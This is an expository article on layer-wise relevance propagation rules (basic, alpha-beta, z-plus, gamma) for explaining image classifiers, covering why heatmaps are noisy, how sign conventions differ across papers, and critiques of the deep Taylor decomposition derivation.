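# Gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus: relevance propagation rules that favor positive contributions in early layers

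## How relevance propagation works and why its heatmaps are noisy

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Given a photograph and the score that the network computed for a class such as "castle", LRP divides the score among the pixels, and each pixel's share is its relevance. Positive relevance marks a pixel as evidence for the class, and negative relevance marks it as evidence against the class. A heatmap shows the relevance of every pixel, usually with red for positive and blue for negative.

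People use heatmaps to check what a classifier relies on because the network itself is far too large to read. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, reports that VGG-16, an image classifier and common test case in this literature, has 138 million parameters and needs about 15.5 billion operations to process one picture. The paper also describes a competition-winning model that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the photographs. Accuracy figures can hide such a strategy, but a heatmap reveals it by marking the tag in red.

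LRP is also fast. In their review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) measured about 204 LRP explanations per second for VGG-16. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and reruns the network for each patch, produced 2.4 per second.

The heatmap depends heavily on the rule for dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons below it. In deep networks, the simplest rule produces noisy, speckled heatmaps, and rules that favor positive contributions came into use largely to fix this.

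### Neurons, weights and layers

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron holds a number, its activation. To compute the activation of neuron k, the network multiplies the activation a_j of each neuron j in the layer below by a weight w_jk, a number that training has fixed for that connection. The product a_j·w_jk is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k. The network adds up all the contributions, usually together with a constant called the bias, to get neuron k's input sum.

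An activation function then turns the input sum into the activation. Many image classifiers use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive input sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU neuron is active if its input sum is positive and inactive otherwise. Because ReLU activations are never negative, a contribution from a ReLU neuron has the same sign as its weight.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes input from the whole layer below. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, and neurons at different positions apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, to their own patches. One filter may respond to vertical edges, another to a particular color. VGG-16 has a stack of convolutional layers followed by a few fully connected layers.

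### The basic rule

LRP begins after the network has processed the image. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a guide to programming the method, uses a photograph for which VGG-16 gives "castle" a score of 11.03 and "church" 9.52. To explain "castle", LRP assigns a relevance of 11.03 to the castle neuron in the output layer and zero to the other 999. It then works down one layer at a time to the pixels. The example uses different rules in different layers, and its heatmap shows the outline of the castle in red and a traffic sign and a roof at the left in blue.

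The basic rule, or LRP-0, splits the relevance R_k of a neuron in proportion to the contributions that the neuron received, signs included. Neuron j collects its shares from all the neurons k that it feeds:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik) · R_k

The sum in the denominator runs over all neurons i that feed neuron k. In a network without biases, it equals the input sum of k.

This rule conserves relevance. For each neuron k, the fractions in the brackets add up to 1 over the neurons below, so k passes down exactly the R_k it received. Total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, and the pixel scores add up to the output score being explained. Samek, Montavon and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which as much current leaves a junction as enters it. With biases, the equality is only approximate. If the denominator includes the bias b_k,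 the neurons below receive R_k·(1 − b_k/z_k), where z_k is the full input sum, and the bias absorbs the rest.

A neuron with contributions of +4, +2 and −5 has an input sum of 1. If it receives a relevance of 1 from the layer above, the basic rule divides each contribution by the input sum and passes down 4, 2 and −5. These add up to 1, as they must, but their absolute values add up to 11.

Other ways of splitting relevance also satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that splits relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions. The neuron above would then pass down 4/11, 2/11 and 5/11, which also add up to 1, but the input that contributed −5 would get the largest positive score. Bach and colleagues rejected such a rule because every input's relevance would have the same sign as the output, which is implausible for most classification problems.

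### Cancellation and what it does over many layers

The factor of 11 comes from cancellation between positive and negative contributions. If p_k is the sum of the positive contributions to neuron k and n_k is the sum of the negative ones, the cancellation ratio is c_k = |n_k| / p_k. For the example neuron, p_k is 6 and n_k is −5, so c_k is 5/6. An active ReLU neuron without a bias always has a c_k below 1, because its input sum must be positive.

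Under the basic rule a neuron hands down (p_k + |n_k|) / (p_k − |n_k|) units in absolute value for each unit it receives. Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, derive a general formula that for the basic rule takes the form

1 + 2c_k / (1 − c_k)

The factor is 1 when nothing cancels, and it grows without limit as c_k approaches 1. They also show that the factors of successive layers multiply. If c is the largest cancellation ratio in each layer, the product of the corresponding factors over all layers is an upper limit on how much the total absolute relevance can grow from the output to the pixels.

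| Cancellation ratio | Absolute relevance handed down per unit received | Upper limit after five such layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 32 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 243 |
| 5/6 | 11 | 161,051 |
| 0.95 | 39 | about 90 million |

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, describe the same process with matrices. Each layer's matrix has one column for each upper neuron, listing the fractions of its relevance that the neuron passes down, and the backward pass multiplies the matrices of all layers. Every column sums to 1, but its entries can be negative, so it can contain a 4 and a −5.

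Real networks stay below the upper limit because neurons share inputs, and positive and negative relevance arriving at the same input cancel at least partly. Suppose each of the three neurons beneath the example neuron also has contributions of +4, +2 and −5. The neuron with relevance 4 then passes down 16, 8 and −20. The neuron with relevance 2 passes down 8, 4 and −10, and the one with relevance −5 passes down −20, −10 and +25. If the nine receiving neurons are all different, the absolute total is 121, which is the limit. If all three neurons have the same three inputs, the shares largely cancel and the total is 11 again. Neurons in a convolutional layer share some of their inputs with their neighbors, so the total is probably somewhere in between.

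In both cases the relevance still sums to 1, so large negative values in the layer must offset the large positive ones. In an image the two are often close together, because a typical filter has positive and negative weights next to each other. An edge detector, for example, adds the brightness on one side of the edge and subtracts it on the other. The viewer sees a scatter of red and blue dots in which the object is hard to make out.

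Bach and colleagues recognized part of this problem from the start, noting that relevance under the basic rule "can take unbounded values" when the input sum is small. They proposed adding a small constant ε to the denominator's absolute value. With ε = 1, the example neuron passes down 2, 1 and −2.5. These shares are half as large in absolute value, but they add up to only 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost.

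### The connection with gradients

Older explanations based on the gradient were already known to have this kind of noise. The gradient of a class score measures how fast the score changes as each pixel's value changes. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value gives a simple explanation called gradient times input. In a ReLU network without biases, applying the basic rule in every layer gives exactly the same result.

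Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, prove it layer by layer, starting at the output. Let g_k be the derivative of the explained score with respect to the activation a_k. At the output neuron, the relevance is the score itself and the derivative is 1, so R_k = a_k·g_k. Suppose this equality also holds in some layer. The denominator of the basic rule equals a_k for every active neuron, so a_k cancels and R_j = a_j · Σ_k w_jk g_k, where the sum runs over the active neurons. By the chain rule of calculus, that sum is g_j, so R_j = a_j·g_j one layer further down. The same step applies to each layer down to the pixels. The proof also covers max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest activation in each patch, and biases, if one treats each bias as an extra input neuron that receives its own share of the relevance. *Not Just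 a Black Box* (2016) arrives at the same equality for piecewise linear activation functions.

A neuron whose inputs almost cancel has a small activation, so under the basic rule it has little relevance to pass down unless its gradient is large. The huge amplification factor then multiplies a small number, and by the equality above, neuron j receives a_j w_jk g_k, which involves no division. The factor is better read as a measure of how much positive and negative relevance must cancel for the relevance passed down to add up to the neuron's own. The noise in the heatmap therefore depends on the noise in the gradient.

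The gradient of a deep ReLU network can be very noisy. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks that take one number as input and output another, with 200 ReLU neurons per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted from each input to the next like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which the value at one point doesn't help predict the value at the next.

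They explain this by noting that the gradient at an input is a sum over all the paths through the network on which every neuron is active. For two typical inputs, half of the neurons in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Each layer therefore halves the fraction of one input's active paths that are also active for the other, so the correlation between the two gradients falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers, and is about 0.001 after ten layers. In residual networks, where connections skip over layers, the correlation falls much more slowly, as about 1/√L with suitable rescaling.

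This result applies to untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. It also compares gradients at different inputs, whereas speckle is variation between the pixels of one image. Maess and colleagues nonetheless name shattered gradients as a cause of noisy gradient-times-input heatmaps, and there is some supporting evidence from trained networks. In the 2020 review by Samek and colleagues, the gradient of VGG-16's "barbell" score changes much faster than the score itself across consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019), Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues applied the basic rule to every layer of VGG-16 for a picture of a cat and a dog. The resulting heatmaps were overly complex, which they attributed to shattering. They add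 that the rule works well in shallower networks such as LeNet-5, as one would expect if depth causes the problem.

The pixel values, the other factor in the product, can also make heatmaps noisy, even in a shallow network. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer on handwritten digits and added random noise to the images. The basic rule's heatmaps were crisp on clean digits and got worse as the noise increased, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable.

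The basic rule is still arithmetically correct, and the complaint is that people can do little with the result. For a given image, a ReLU network computes the same output as a particular linear function, and the basic rule splits that output into the function's terms.

The rules that favor positive contributions change how relevance is split at each neuron. The alpha-beta rule gives the positive and negative contributions fixed total shares of the relevance. The z-plus rule gives all the relevance to the positive contributions. The gamma rule strengthens the positive contributions by an adjustable amount and keeps the negative ones in the calculation. The main objection to these rules is that a heatmap built mostly from positive contributions can look nearly the same whichever class it is meant to explain.

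## The alpha-beta rule, which gives positive and negative contributions separate shares

Adding ε to the denominator keeps the basic rule's shares within bounds, but some relevance is lost. Bach and colleagues proposed the alpha-beta rule in the same paper, and it avoids this loss. It adds up the positive and negative contributions separately and divides each contribution by the total for its own sign. Numbers of the same sign cannot cancel, so neither total comes near zero merely because a neuron's inputs offset each other. Separating the signs also lets the user decide how much counter-evidence the heatmap shows.

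With p_k and n_k for the positive and negative sums, the alpha-beta rule is

R_j = Σ_k [ α · (a_j w_jk)⁺ / p_k − β · (a_j w_jk)⁻ / n_k ] · R_k, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

The plus sign means that negative contributions are set to zero, and the minus sign means that positive ones are. Both fractions are zero or positive, because the second divides one negative number by another. The rule splits α·R_k among the positive contributions to neuron k and −β·R_k among the negative ones. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a 2017 tutorial paper, calls the second amount "counter-relevance", which goes to the lower neurons in proportion to how much each one inhibited neuron k.

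The most common setting with a beta above zero is α = 2 and β = 1, or alpha2-beta1 for short. For the earlier neuron, with contributions of +4, +2 and −5 and a relevance of 1, this setting assigns 2 to the positive contributions together and −1 to the negative one. The positive contributions add up to 6, so they get 2 · 4/6 = 4/3 and 2 · 2/6 = 2/3. Under the basic rule, the shares were 4, 2 and −5.

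If the neuron's own relevance is −1, all the signs flip, and the shares are −4/3, −2/3 and +1. An input therefore counts as evidence for the class if it lowers the activation of a neuron that counts as evidence against the class.

### Why the rule conserves relevance

For any neuron k, the positive contributions from the neurons below sum to p_k, so their fractions add up to p_k / p_k = 1. The negative contributions sum to n_k, so their fractions also add up to 1. Neuron k therefore passes down α·R_k − β·R_k, which equals R_k because α − β = 1. This holds regardless of the size of the input sum. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, present this as the advantage over adding ε.

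The proof assumes that the neuron has no bias and receives contributions of both signs. Bach and colleagues add a positive bias to p_k and a negative one to n_k, and the bias then takes a share like any other input. Suppose a neuron has contributions of +4, +2 and −1 and a bias of −4. The sums are 6 and −5, as before, and alpha2-beta1 gives the three inputs 4/3, 2/3 and −1/5. The layer below therefore receives 1.8 in total, more than the neuron's relevance of 1, because the bias takes −0.8.

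If a neuron's contributions are all positive, n_k is zero and the second fraction is 0/0. The 2017 tutorial paper recommends small stabilizing terms to prevent division by zero. Such a term makes the fraction zero, but the neuron then passes down 2·R_k, which doubles the relevance. A program can avoid this by using α = 1 for these neurons, which are probably uncommon in layers where each neuron has hundreds of weights of both signs.

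### Three notations

The sign of beta differs from paper to paper. Bach and colleagues put a plus before the second term and require α + β = 1, and they set α = 2 and β = −1. Later papers still use this form, including *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) and *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* by Nyiri and Gibaru (2025).

The form with a minus sign appeared in 2015, the same year as the original, in the supplement to *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* by Montavon, Bach and colleagues. The name alpha2-beta1 follows this form. Zennit, a software library for LRP, also takes alpha and beta as positive numbers, with defaults of 2 and 1.

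Since alpha is always beta plus 1, one parameter is enough to specify the rule. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) write alpha as 1 + β and call this the β-rule. Binder and colleagues kept that form in their 2025 analysis of value bounds.

| Condition | Total for positive contributions | Total for negative contributions | Alpha2-beta1 in this notation |
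|---|---|---|---|
| α + β = 1 | α·R_k | β·R_k | α = 2, β = −1 |
| α − β = 1 | α·R_k | −β·R_k | α = 2, β = 1 |
| β ≥ 0, no alpha | (1 + β)·R_k | −β·R_k | β = 1 |

Mixing up the two sign conventions can cause large errors. If someone enters α = 2 and β = −1 into a program that uses α − β = 1 without checking the condition, the negative contributions get a weight of +1 instead of −1. Each neuron then passes down three times its relevance, so the total grows by a factor of 243 over five layers.

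The condition α + β = 1 also allows settings that the other two forms exclude by requiring β ≥ 0. Bach and colleagues illustrate their conservation formula with one such setting, α = β = 1/2. On the example neuron, this gives shares of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the input that contributed −5 gets the largest positive score. They had rejected splitting by absolute size for much the same reason.

### A total that does not depend on cancellation

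The shares 4/3, 2/3 and −1 have absolute values that add up to 3, compared with 11 under the basic rule. For any neuron with contributions of both signs and no bias, this total is α + β per unit of relevance received, since the positive shares add up to α and the negative ones to −β. If the −5 is changed to −5.9, the inputs sum to only 0.1 and the basic rule's total rises to 119, but the alpha2-beta1 shares do not change. The fixed total also limits how fast relevance can grow over many layers.

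The innsight paper presents the alpha-beta rule as a way to keep relevance from growing very large. The rule does limit the fractions at a single neuron, but in a ReLU network without biases, a neuron with a tiny input sum usually has little relevance to divide. The rule also changes how much that neuron's inputs count compared with the inputs of other neurons.

The size of the change depends on the cancellation ratio c_k. For each unit of relevance, the basic rule gives the positive contributions 1/(1 − c_k) in total and the negative ones −c_k/(1 − c_k), while the alpha-beta rule gives them α and −β. The alpha-beta rule therefore multiplies every positive share by α(1 − c_k) and every negative share by β(1 − c_k)/c_k. Both factors approach zero as c_k approaches 1, so neurons whose inputs almost cancel lose most of their influence on the heatmap. However, the result no longer equals gradient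 times input.

### When the rule enlarges the negative share

The constant total of 3 can exceed the total under the basic rule. A neuron with contributions of +4, +2 and −1 has an input sum of 5, and the basic rule gives shares of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2. Alpha2-beta1 gives 4/3, 2/3 and −1. Its positive shares are two thirds larger than those under the basic rule, and its negative share is five times as large.

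| Contributions | Cancellation ratio | Basic rule, positive and negative totals | Alpha2-beta1, positive and negative totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +2, −1 | 1/6 | +1.2 and −0.2 | +2 and −1 |
| +4, +2, −3 | 1/2 | +2 and −1 | +2 and −1 |
| +4, +2, −5 | 5/6 | +6 and −5 | +2 and −1 |

The two rules agree exactly when the cancellation ratio c_k equals β/α, which is 1/2 in this case. Above that ratio, the alpha-beta rule shrinks the negative total relative to the positive one. Below it, the rule enlarges the negative total relative to the positive one, so a beta above zero does not always favor positive contributions. Only alpha1-beta0 never increases the relative weight of negative contributions, because it drops them altogether.

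In their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, Samek and colleagues recommend the alpha-beta and gamma rules for the lower convolutional layers. They explain that the effect of each pixel is hard to isolate in these layers, and that favoring positive contributions lets a group of pixels share the relevance. However, alpha2-beta1 favors positive contributions only at neurons with strong cancellation.

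The negative share also doesn't depend on the size of the negative contributions. If the −1 shrinks to −0.001, its input still gets a relevance of −1, and that relevance becomes zero only when the contribution is exactly zero. When a neuron has several negative contributions, the rule always divides a total of −β among them in proportion to their size.

Bach and colleagues defend the fixed ratio by noting that a ReLU neuron fires only when its input is positive. They therefore consider it reasonable that a neuron's negative shares amount to half of its positive ones under their setting, and can never exceed them in general. This argument supports a ratio β/α below 1, but every beta the rule allows meets that condition. It gives no reason to prefer 1/2, or to use the same ratio for a neuron with hardly any negative input and for one that is close to inactive.

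### What alpha2-beta1 heatmaps look like

Bach and colleagues compared the alpha2-beta1 setting with the basic rule, stabilized by an ε of 0.01 or 100, on a ready-made classifier from the Caffe package that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The smaller ε produced the most finely grained heatmaps, with the most negative relevance. The alpha2-beta1 heatmaps were mostly positive, which Bach and colleagues attribute to the ratio of 1 to 2.

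That explanation is incomplete, because the ratio holds at each neuron, not for the whole heatmap. After one layer, a relevance of 1 has become +2 and −1. In the next layer, the +2 becomes +4 and −2, and the −1 becomes −2 and +1. If no two shares reach the same neuron, the totals are +5 and −4. Mostly positive heatmaps therefore also depend on shares of opposite sign canceling at the same neuron. If all the neurons have the same inputs and the same contributions, the totals stay at +2 and −1.

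In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), LRP developers Samek, Montavon and colleagues described these heatmaps as "nice-looking and sharp". They wrote that the setting works for a wide range of networks while still showing contradicting evidence, but that no single rule suits every model and dataset. The choice of 2 and 1 seems to be largely a matter of habit. When Samek, Binder and colleagues compared LRP with two older heatmap methods in 2015, they took the setting from Bach and colleagues "without having optimized the parameters".

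A beta above zero tends to make heatmaps sparser, with fewer pixels carrying most of the relevance. A likely reason is that each pixel feeds many neurons, and negative relevance from one neuron partly cancels positive relevance from another. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019) describes such an effect in a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Positive contributions close to healthy tissue get lower scores because they overlap with regions that inhibit the network's neurons. Early Alzheimer's disease can be confined to small areas, so the paper suggests that a lower beta may give more meaningful heatmaps by showing positive contributions regardless of what surrounds them.

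How well alpha2-beta1 works depends on the network. Montavon, Bach and colleagues found that it did well on CaffeNet, an image classifier of moderate depth. On the deeper GoogleNet its heatmaps were too sparse, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits it produced a lot of negative relevance. They also found that heatmaps from deep Taylor decomposition, whose rules for the hidden layers keep only positive contributions, looked similar on every network, whereas LRP needed different settings for each. But the LRP heatmaps were sharper and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image.

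Nyiri and Gibaru mainly object to this need for tuning. Their rule has no parameters to set because it divides each contribution by the number of inputs instead of by a sum, but it conserves relevance only up to a constant factor.

In an early numerical comparison, Binder, Montavon and colleagues replaced pixels with random colors, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how fast the class score fell. They measured the area under the curve of the score, which is lower when the heatmap ranks the important pixels nearer the top. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, alpha2-beta1 scored about 49 points lower than alpha1-beta0, and the gap was about the same on 5,000 pictures of places. The basic rule with ε = 1 scored lower still, by about another 43 points on ImageNet and 15 on the places. In these runs, LRP passed relevance through the networks' normalization layers unchanged. On CIFAR-10,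 a set of small pictures, alpha2-beta1 scored 56.1 and the basic rule with ε = 0.01 scored 37.1.

So in this test, some counter-relevance was better than none, but separating the signs was worse than stabilizing the denominator. Each run used one rule for all the ordinary layers, so the results are weak evidence about using alpha-beta in the early layers alone.

The 2017 tutorial paper instead recommends alpha1-beta0 as the default for hidden layers, partly because it had proved more stable on GoogleNet. It recommends switching to alpha2-beta1 if the heatmaps are too diffuse or the user needs to see negative relevance.

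## Alpha1-beta0 and the z-plus rule, which keep positive contributions only

Setting α to 1 and β to 0 removes the second term of the alpha-beta rule and leaves

R_j = Σ_k [ (a_j w_jk)⁺ / p_k ] · R_k

Each neuron now passes all its relevance to the inputs that raised its input sum, in proportion to how much they raised it. The example neuron has contributions of +4, +2 and −5, so its positive contributions sum to 6. If its relevance is 1, it passes 2/3 to the first input, 1/3 to the second and none to the third.

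The name z-plus comes from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, where z denotes a contribution. Z-plus keeps the inputs with positive weights, while alpha1-beta0 keeps the positive contributions. The two rules are the same as long as no activation is negative, which holds after every ReLU layer. The gamma rule approaches z-plus as gamma grows without limit.

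### Reasons for dropping negative contributions

The shares are never negative and add up to 1. If the explained score is positive, every neuron and pixel therefore gets a relevance of zero or more, and the relevances in each layer add up to the score. The sum of absolute relevances can't grow as they are propagated toward the input, however deep the network is and however strongly its inputs cancel.

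Non-negative numbers that add up to 1 can also serve as probabilities, here for a random walk that starts at the output neuron and moves down one layer at a time. From the example neuron, the walk moves to the first input with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3. A pixel's relevance is the output score times the probability that the walk ends at that pixel.

Another argument for keeping only positive contributions is that they make a ReLU neuron active, while negative ones only reduce its activation. An explanation of why the neuron fired can therefore leave out the negative ones. They still affect how much relevance the neuron has, because they lower its activation, but they don't affect how it divides that relevance among its inputs. If the example neuron had a negative contribution of −1 instead of −5, its activation would be 5 instead of 1, and under the account of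 relevance given below it would have about five times as much relevance to pass down.

The deep Taylor paper gives another reason to prefer non-negative heatmaps. It treats the output as the amount of some object in the picture, so an output of zero means that the object is absent. A heatmap that is both conservative and non-negative must then be blank, whereas a signed heatmap could show large amounts of positive and negative relevance that cancel.

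The paper states explicitly that using a non-negative heatmap means assuming the model is free of contradictory evidence. The two properties are also not enough to single out a good rule, since spreading the score evenly over all pixels satisfies both, and so does giving the whole score to the first pixel. The paper therefore looks for a derivation that leads to a particular rule.

### Taylor expansion around a root point

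A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus its slope there times the distance moved. If the function f is zero at the reference point x̃, which makes x̃ a root point, the first part drops out:

f(x) ≈ Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p)

Each term belongs to one pixel p and can serve as its relevance. In the paper's example of a building detector, the root point is the input photograph with the building blurred. The difference between the two images contains only the building, so only its pixels get relevance.

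Searching for the nearest root point of a whole network is slow and may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands each neuron separately, using a formula to find its root point directly.

The derivation begins with a single layer of ReLU neurons whose activations a_k simply add up to the output. All biases b_k must be zero or negative. Activations of a ReLU layer can add up to zero only if every one of them is zero, so that is the root point for the output. The slope with respect to each a_k is 1, and each neuron gets its own activation as relevance:

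R_k = a_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k)

This expresses the relevance of neuron k through the activations below it, which allows a second expansion. An inactive neuron has nothing to pass down. For an active one, the search for a root starts at the actual activations and follows a straight line, subtracting t·v_j from each a_j for some chosen direction v. The input sum reaches zero when t = R_k / Σ_i v_i w_ik. Multiplying the distance that input j has moved by the slope w_jk gives its share:

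R_j←k = ( v_j w_jk / Σ_i v_i w_ik ) · R_k

Any direction that lowers the input sum yields a propagation rule. The direction v_j = w_jk leads to the nearest root and yields the w²-rule, which splits relevance in proportion to the squared weights. But the nearest root may include negative activations, which the ReLU layer below cannot produce.

For non-negative inputs, the paper searches for a root only on the line segment from the actual activations to a point where the inputs with positive weights are zero and the others are unchanged. No activation on this segment is negative. At the far end, only the negative contributions and the bias remain, so the input sum is zero or below and the segment must contain a root. The direction is v_j = a_j for inputs with positive weights and v_j = 0 for the rest. Putting this into the formula for the shares gives z-plus.

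The example neuron could have input activations of 4, 2 and 5, with weights of 1, 1 and −1 and no bias. Its input sum and its relevance are then both 1. A full step along the direction (4, 2, 0) would lower the input sum by 6, so a sixth of a step brings it to zero, at the root point (10/3, 5/3, 5). The inputs fall by 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and because the first two weights are 1, these are also their shares of the relevance. In effect, the expansion compares the neuron with the same neuron after each supporting input has been reduced by a sixth, which is just enough to turn it off.

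Samek and colleagues consider this closeness an advantage. They attribute the basic rule's noise to its root point at the origin. This point is far from the actual activations, and they expect that distance to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. For the example neuron, the origin is 6.7 away from the actual activations, and the z-plus root is 0.75 away.

Without the condition on biases, the segment might not contain a root. With a bias of +7, the example neuron would still have an input sum of 2 at the far end. Ordinary trained networks have positive biases, which take a share of the relevance as they do under the alpha-beta rule. With a bias of +2, the positive total is 8, so the inputs receive shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 0, and the bias takes the remaining 1/4, which never reaches the pixels.

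### Extending the derivation to many layers

In a deeper network the relevance of neuron k is no longer equal to its activation. If the layer above has already used z-plus, then

R_k = a_k · c_k, where c_k = Σ_l w_kl⁺ · R_l / p_l

Here c_k is a new factor, not the cancellation ratio. The sum runs over the neurons l that k feeds, and p_l is the positive sum of neuron l. The paper argues that c_k depends only weakly on the activations below neuron k and treats it as a constant. R_k is then an ordinary ReLU neuron multiplied by a constant, so the one-layer derivation applies again at each layer down to the first. Samek and colleagues defend treating c_k as constant by noting that the activations enter it only through nested sums, which dilute the effect of each one.

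With this shortcut, every hidden layer has to use z-plus. Pixel values can be negative after preprocessing, so the first layer can instead use the w²-rule or the z-B rule, which limits the search for a root to the permitted range of pixel values. The paper also tries a slower alternative that trains a small extra model to predict R_k from the activations below.

### Results on digits and photographs

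The first tests used pairs of handwritten digits side by side. Two networks learned to output 100 if the picture contained a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9, and zero if it contained no digit from 0 to 3. The deeper network had two ReLU layers of 400 neurons each. The experimenters used z-plus for its upper part and the z-B rule for the step to the pixels.

With z-plus, the pixel scores added up to the output with an average error of 0.0, and none was negative. The average error was 14.7 for a Taylor expansion of the whole network around its nearest root and 6.0 for the version with a learned relevance model. Alpha2-beta1 on the same network produced an average of 42.4 units of negative relevance per picture. These figures are weak evidence of quality, because the algebra guarantees conservation and non-negative scores for z-plus, and an evenly gray heatmap would have both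 properties too.

The heatmaps are better evidence. For the deeper network, both sensitivity analysis, which scores pixels by their squared gradient, and the whole-network expansion gave noisy and incomplete heatmaps on the digit pairs. The deep Taylor heatmaps were complete and looked much like those for the shallow network.

The paper applied the method to photographs using CaffeNet and GoogleNet, without retraining either network. The heatmaps covered whole objects and emphasized distinctive parts such as a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head and the flame above matchsticks. They marked both frogs in one picture and mostly left out distracting structure such as the wood pattern behind the matches. They did worse on sheep against a background of similar color and on a scooter in a busy street, where much of the relevance went to the background. These observations come from visual inspection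 of a handful of images. In the later pixel-replacement test described above, alpha1-beta0 did worst.

Samek and colleagues still suggest trying alpha1-beta0 first in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, because it has no parameter to tune. They find its heatmaps somewhat unselective for ordinary image classifiers, but report that it has worked better for them in pruning, which uses relevance to choose which parts of a network to remove.

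### The same formula from a random walk

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) arrived at the z-plus formula without a Taylor expansion in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. To locate the object that a classifier had named, they adapted an older model of human visual attention in which neurons compete. In that model, each winning neuron selects the strongest of the neurons below it, layer by layer, which produces a map of winners and losers. Zhang and colleagues made the selection random so that the map could also show values in between.

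Given that neuron k has won, neuron j below it wins next with a probability proportional to a_j·w_jk if the weight is positive, and with probability zero otherwise. Dividing by the sum of these products over all positive weights makes the probabilities add up to 1 and gives the z-plus split. A neuron's relevance is its overall probability of winning, which equals the expected number of times a random walk from the output down visits it. The walk is an absorbing Markov chain, meaning that it always ends in a final state, here a neuron of the lowest layer considered.

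The argument assumes that activations are never negative and that each neuron detects some visual feature, with a higher activation meaning more confidence that the feature is present. A neuron with a negative weight can then only inhibit the neuron above it, so Zhang and colleagues exclude it from the competition. The activation measures how strongly the feature appears in the image, and the weight measures how strongly the neuron above responds to that feature. The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which rests on observations of trained networks. That assumption also leaves out cases where the absence of a feature is informative, such as a neuron that tells two similar animals apart by a missing stripe.

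In practice, the method stops at an intermediate layer, adds up the probabilities over all filters at each position and enlarges the result. It doesn't continue to the pixels, whose values can be negative after the mean color is subtracted. Its maps are therefore coarser than LRP heatmaps, and the results below don't apply directly to z-plus when it is used down to the pixels.

One test measured how well each method could place a box around the main object in about 50,000 ImageNet images. Using GoogleNet, excitation backprop got 38.7% of the boxes wrong, compared with 41.6% for the gradient and 57.8% for the LRP software of the time. Another test, the pointing game, counts a hit when the highest point of the map falls on the named object. Excitation backprop did no better than the gradient on this test.

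| Method, on GoogleNet | Pointing game, VOC07, all images | Pointing game, VOC07, difficult images | Box errors, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 79.3% | 61.4% | 41.6% |
| LRP | 72.8% | 50.2% | 57.8% |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3% | 60.4% | 38.7% |
| Excitation backprop, contrastive | 85.1% | 72.3% | 57.0% |

VOC07 is a set of photographs with labeled objects. Its difficult images show a small target along with at least one object of another kind. The contrastive variant subtracts a second map, computed for an artificial output neuron whose weights have the opposite signs, and so reintroduces negative weights at the top layer only. It was the best method at picking out one object among several and among the worst at covering a single large one. The positive-only map thus seems well suited to showing an object's extent but less suited to separating it from its neighbors.

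### Sixt and Landgraf's attack on the derivation

LRP's developers have often cited deep Taylor decomposition as a theoretical foundation for their rules. Samek and colleagues write that, seen this way, the rules "no longer appear to be heuristically defined". Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined this foundation in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* and concluded that it can be used to justify almost any heatmap.

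They start from the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a single linear function within each. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. In another region, the gradient may be completely different, and the error is unbounded. Deep networks can have an enormous number of regions, so each may be tiny.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer, which was meant to make good root points easier to find, does not widen the choice of root points. At every layer, the permitted root points must lie within the linear region of the whole remaining network, from that layer up to the explained output.

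They then consider two cases. If the root points stay fixed when the activations change slightly, the layer-by-layer procedure reduces to

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. With a root at zero that itself has no relevance, this is gradient times input, the noisy explanation that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on.

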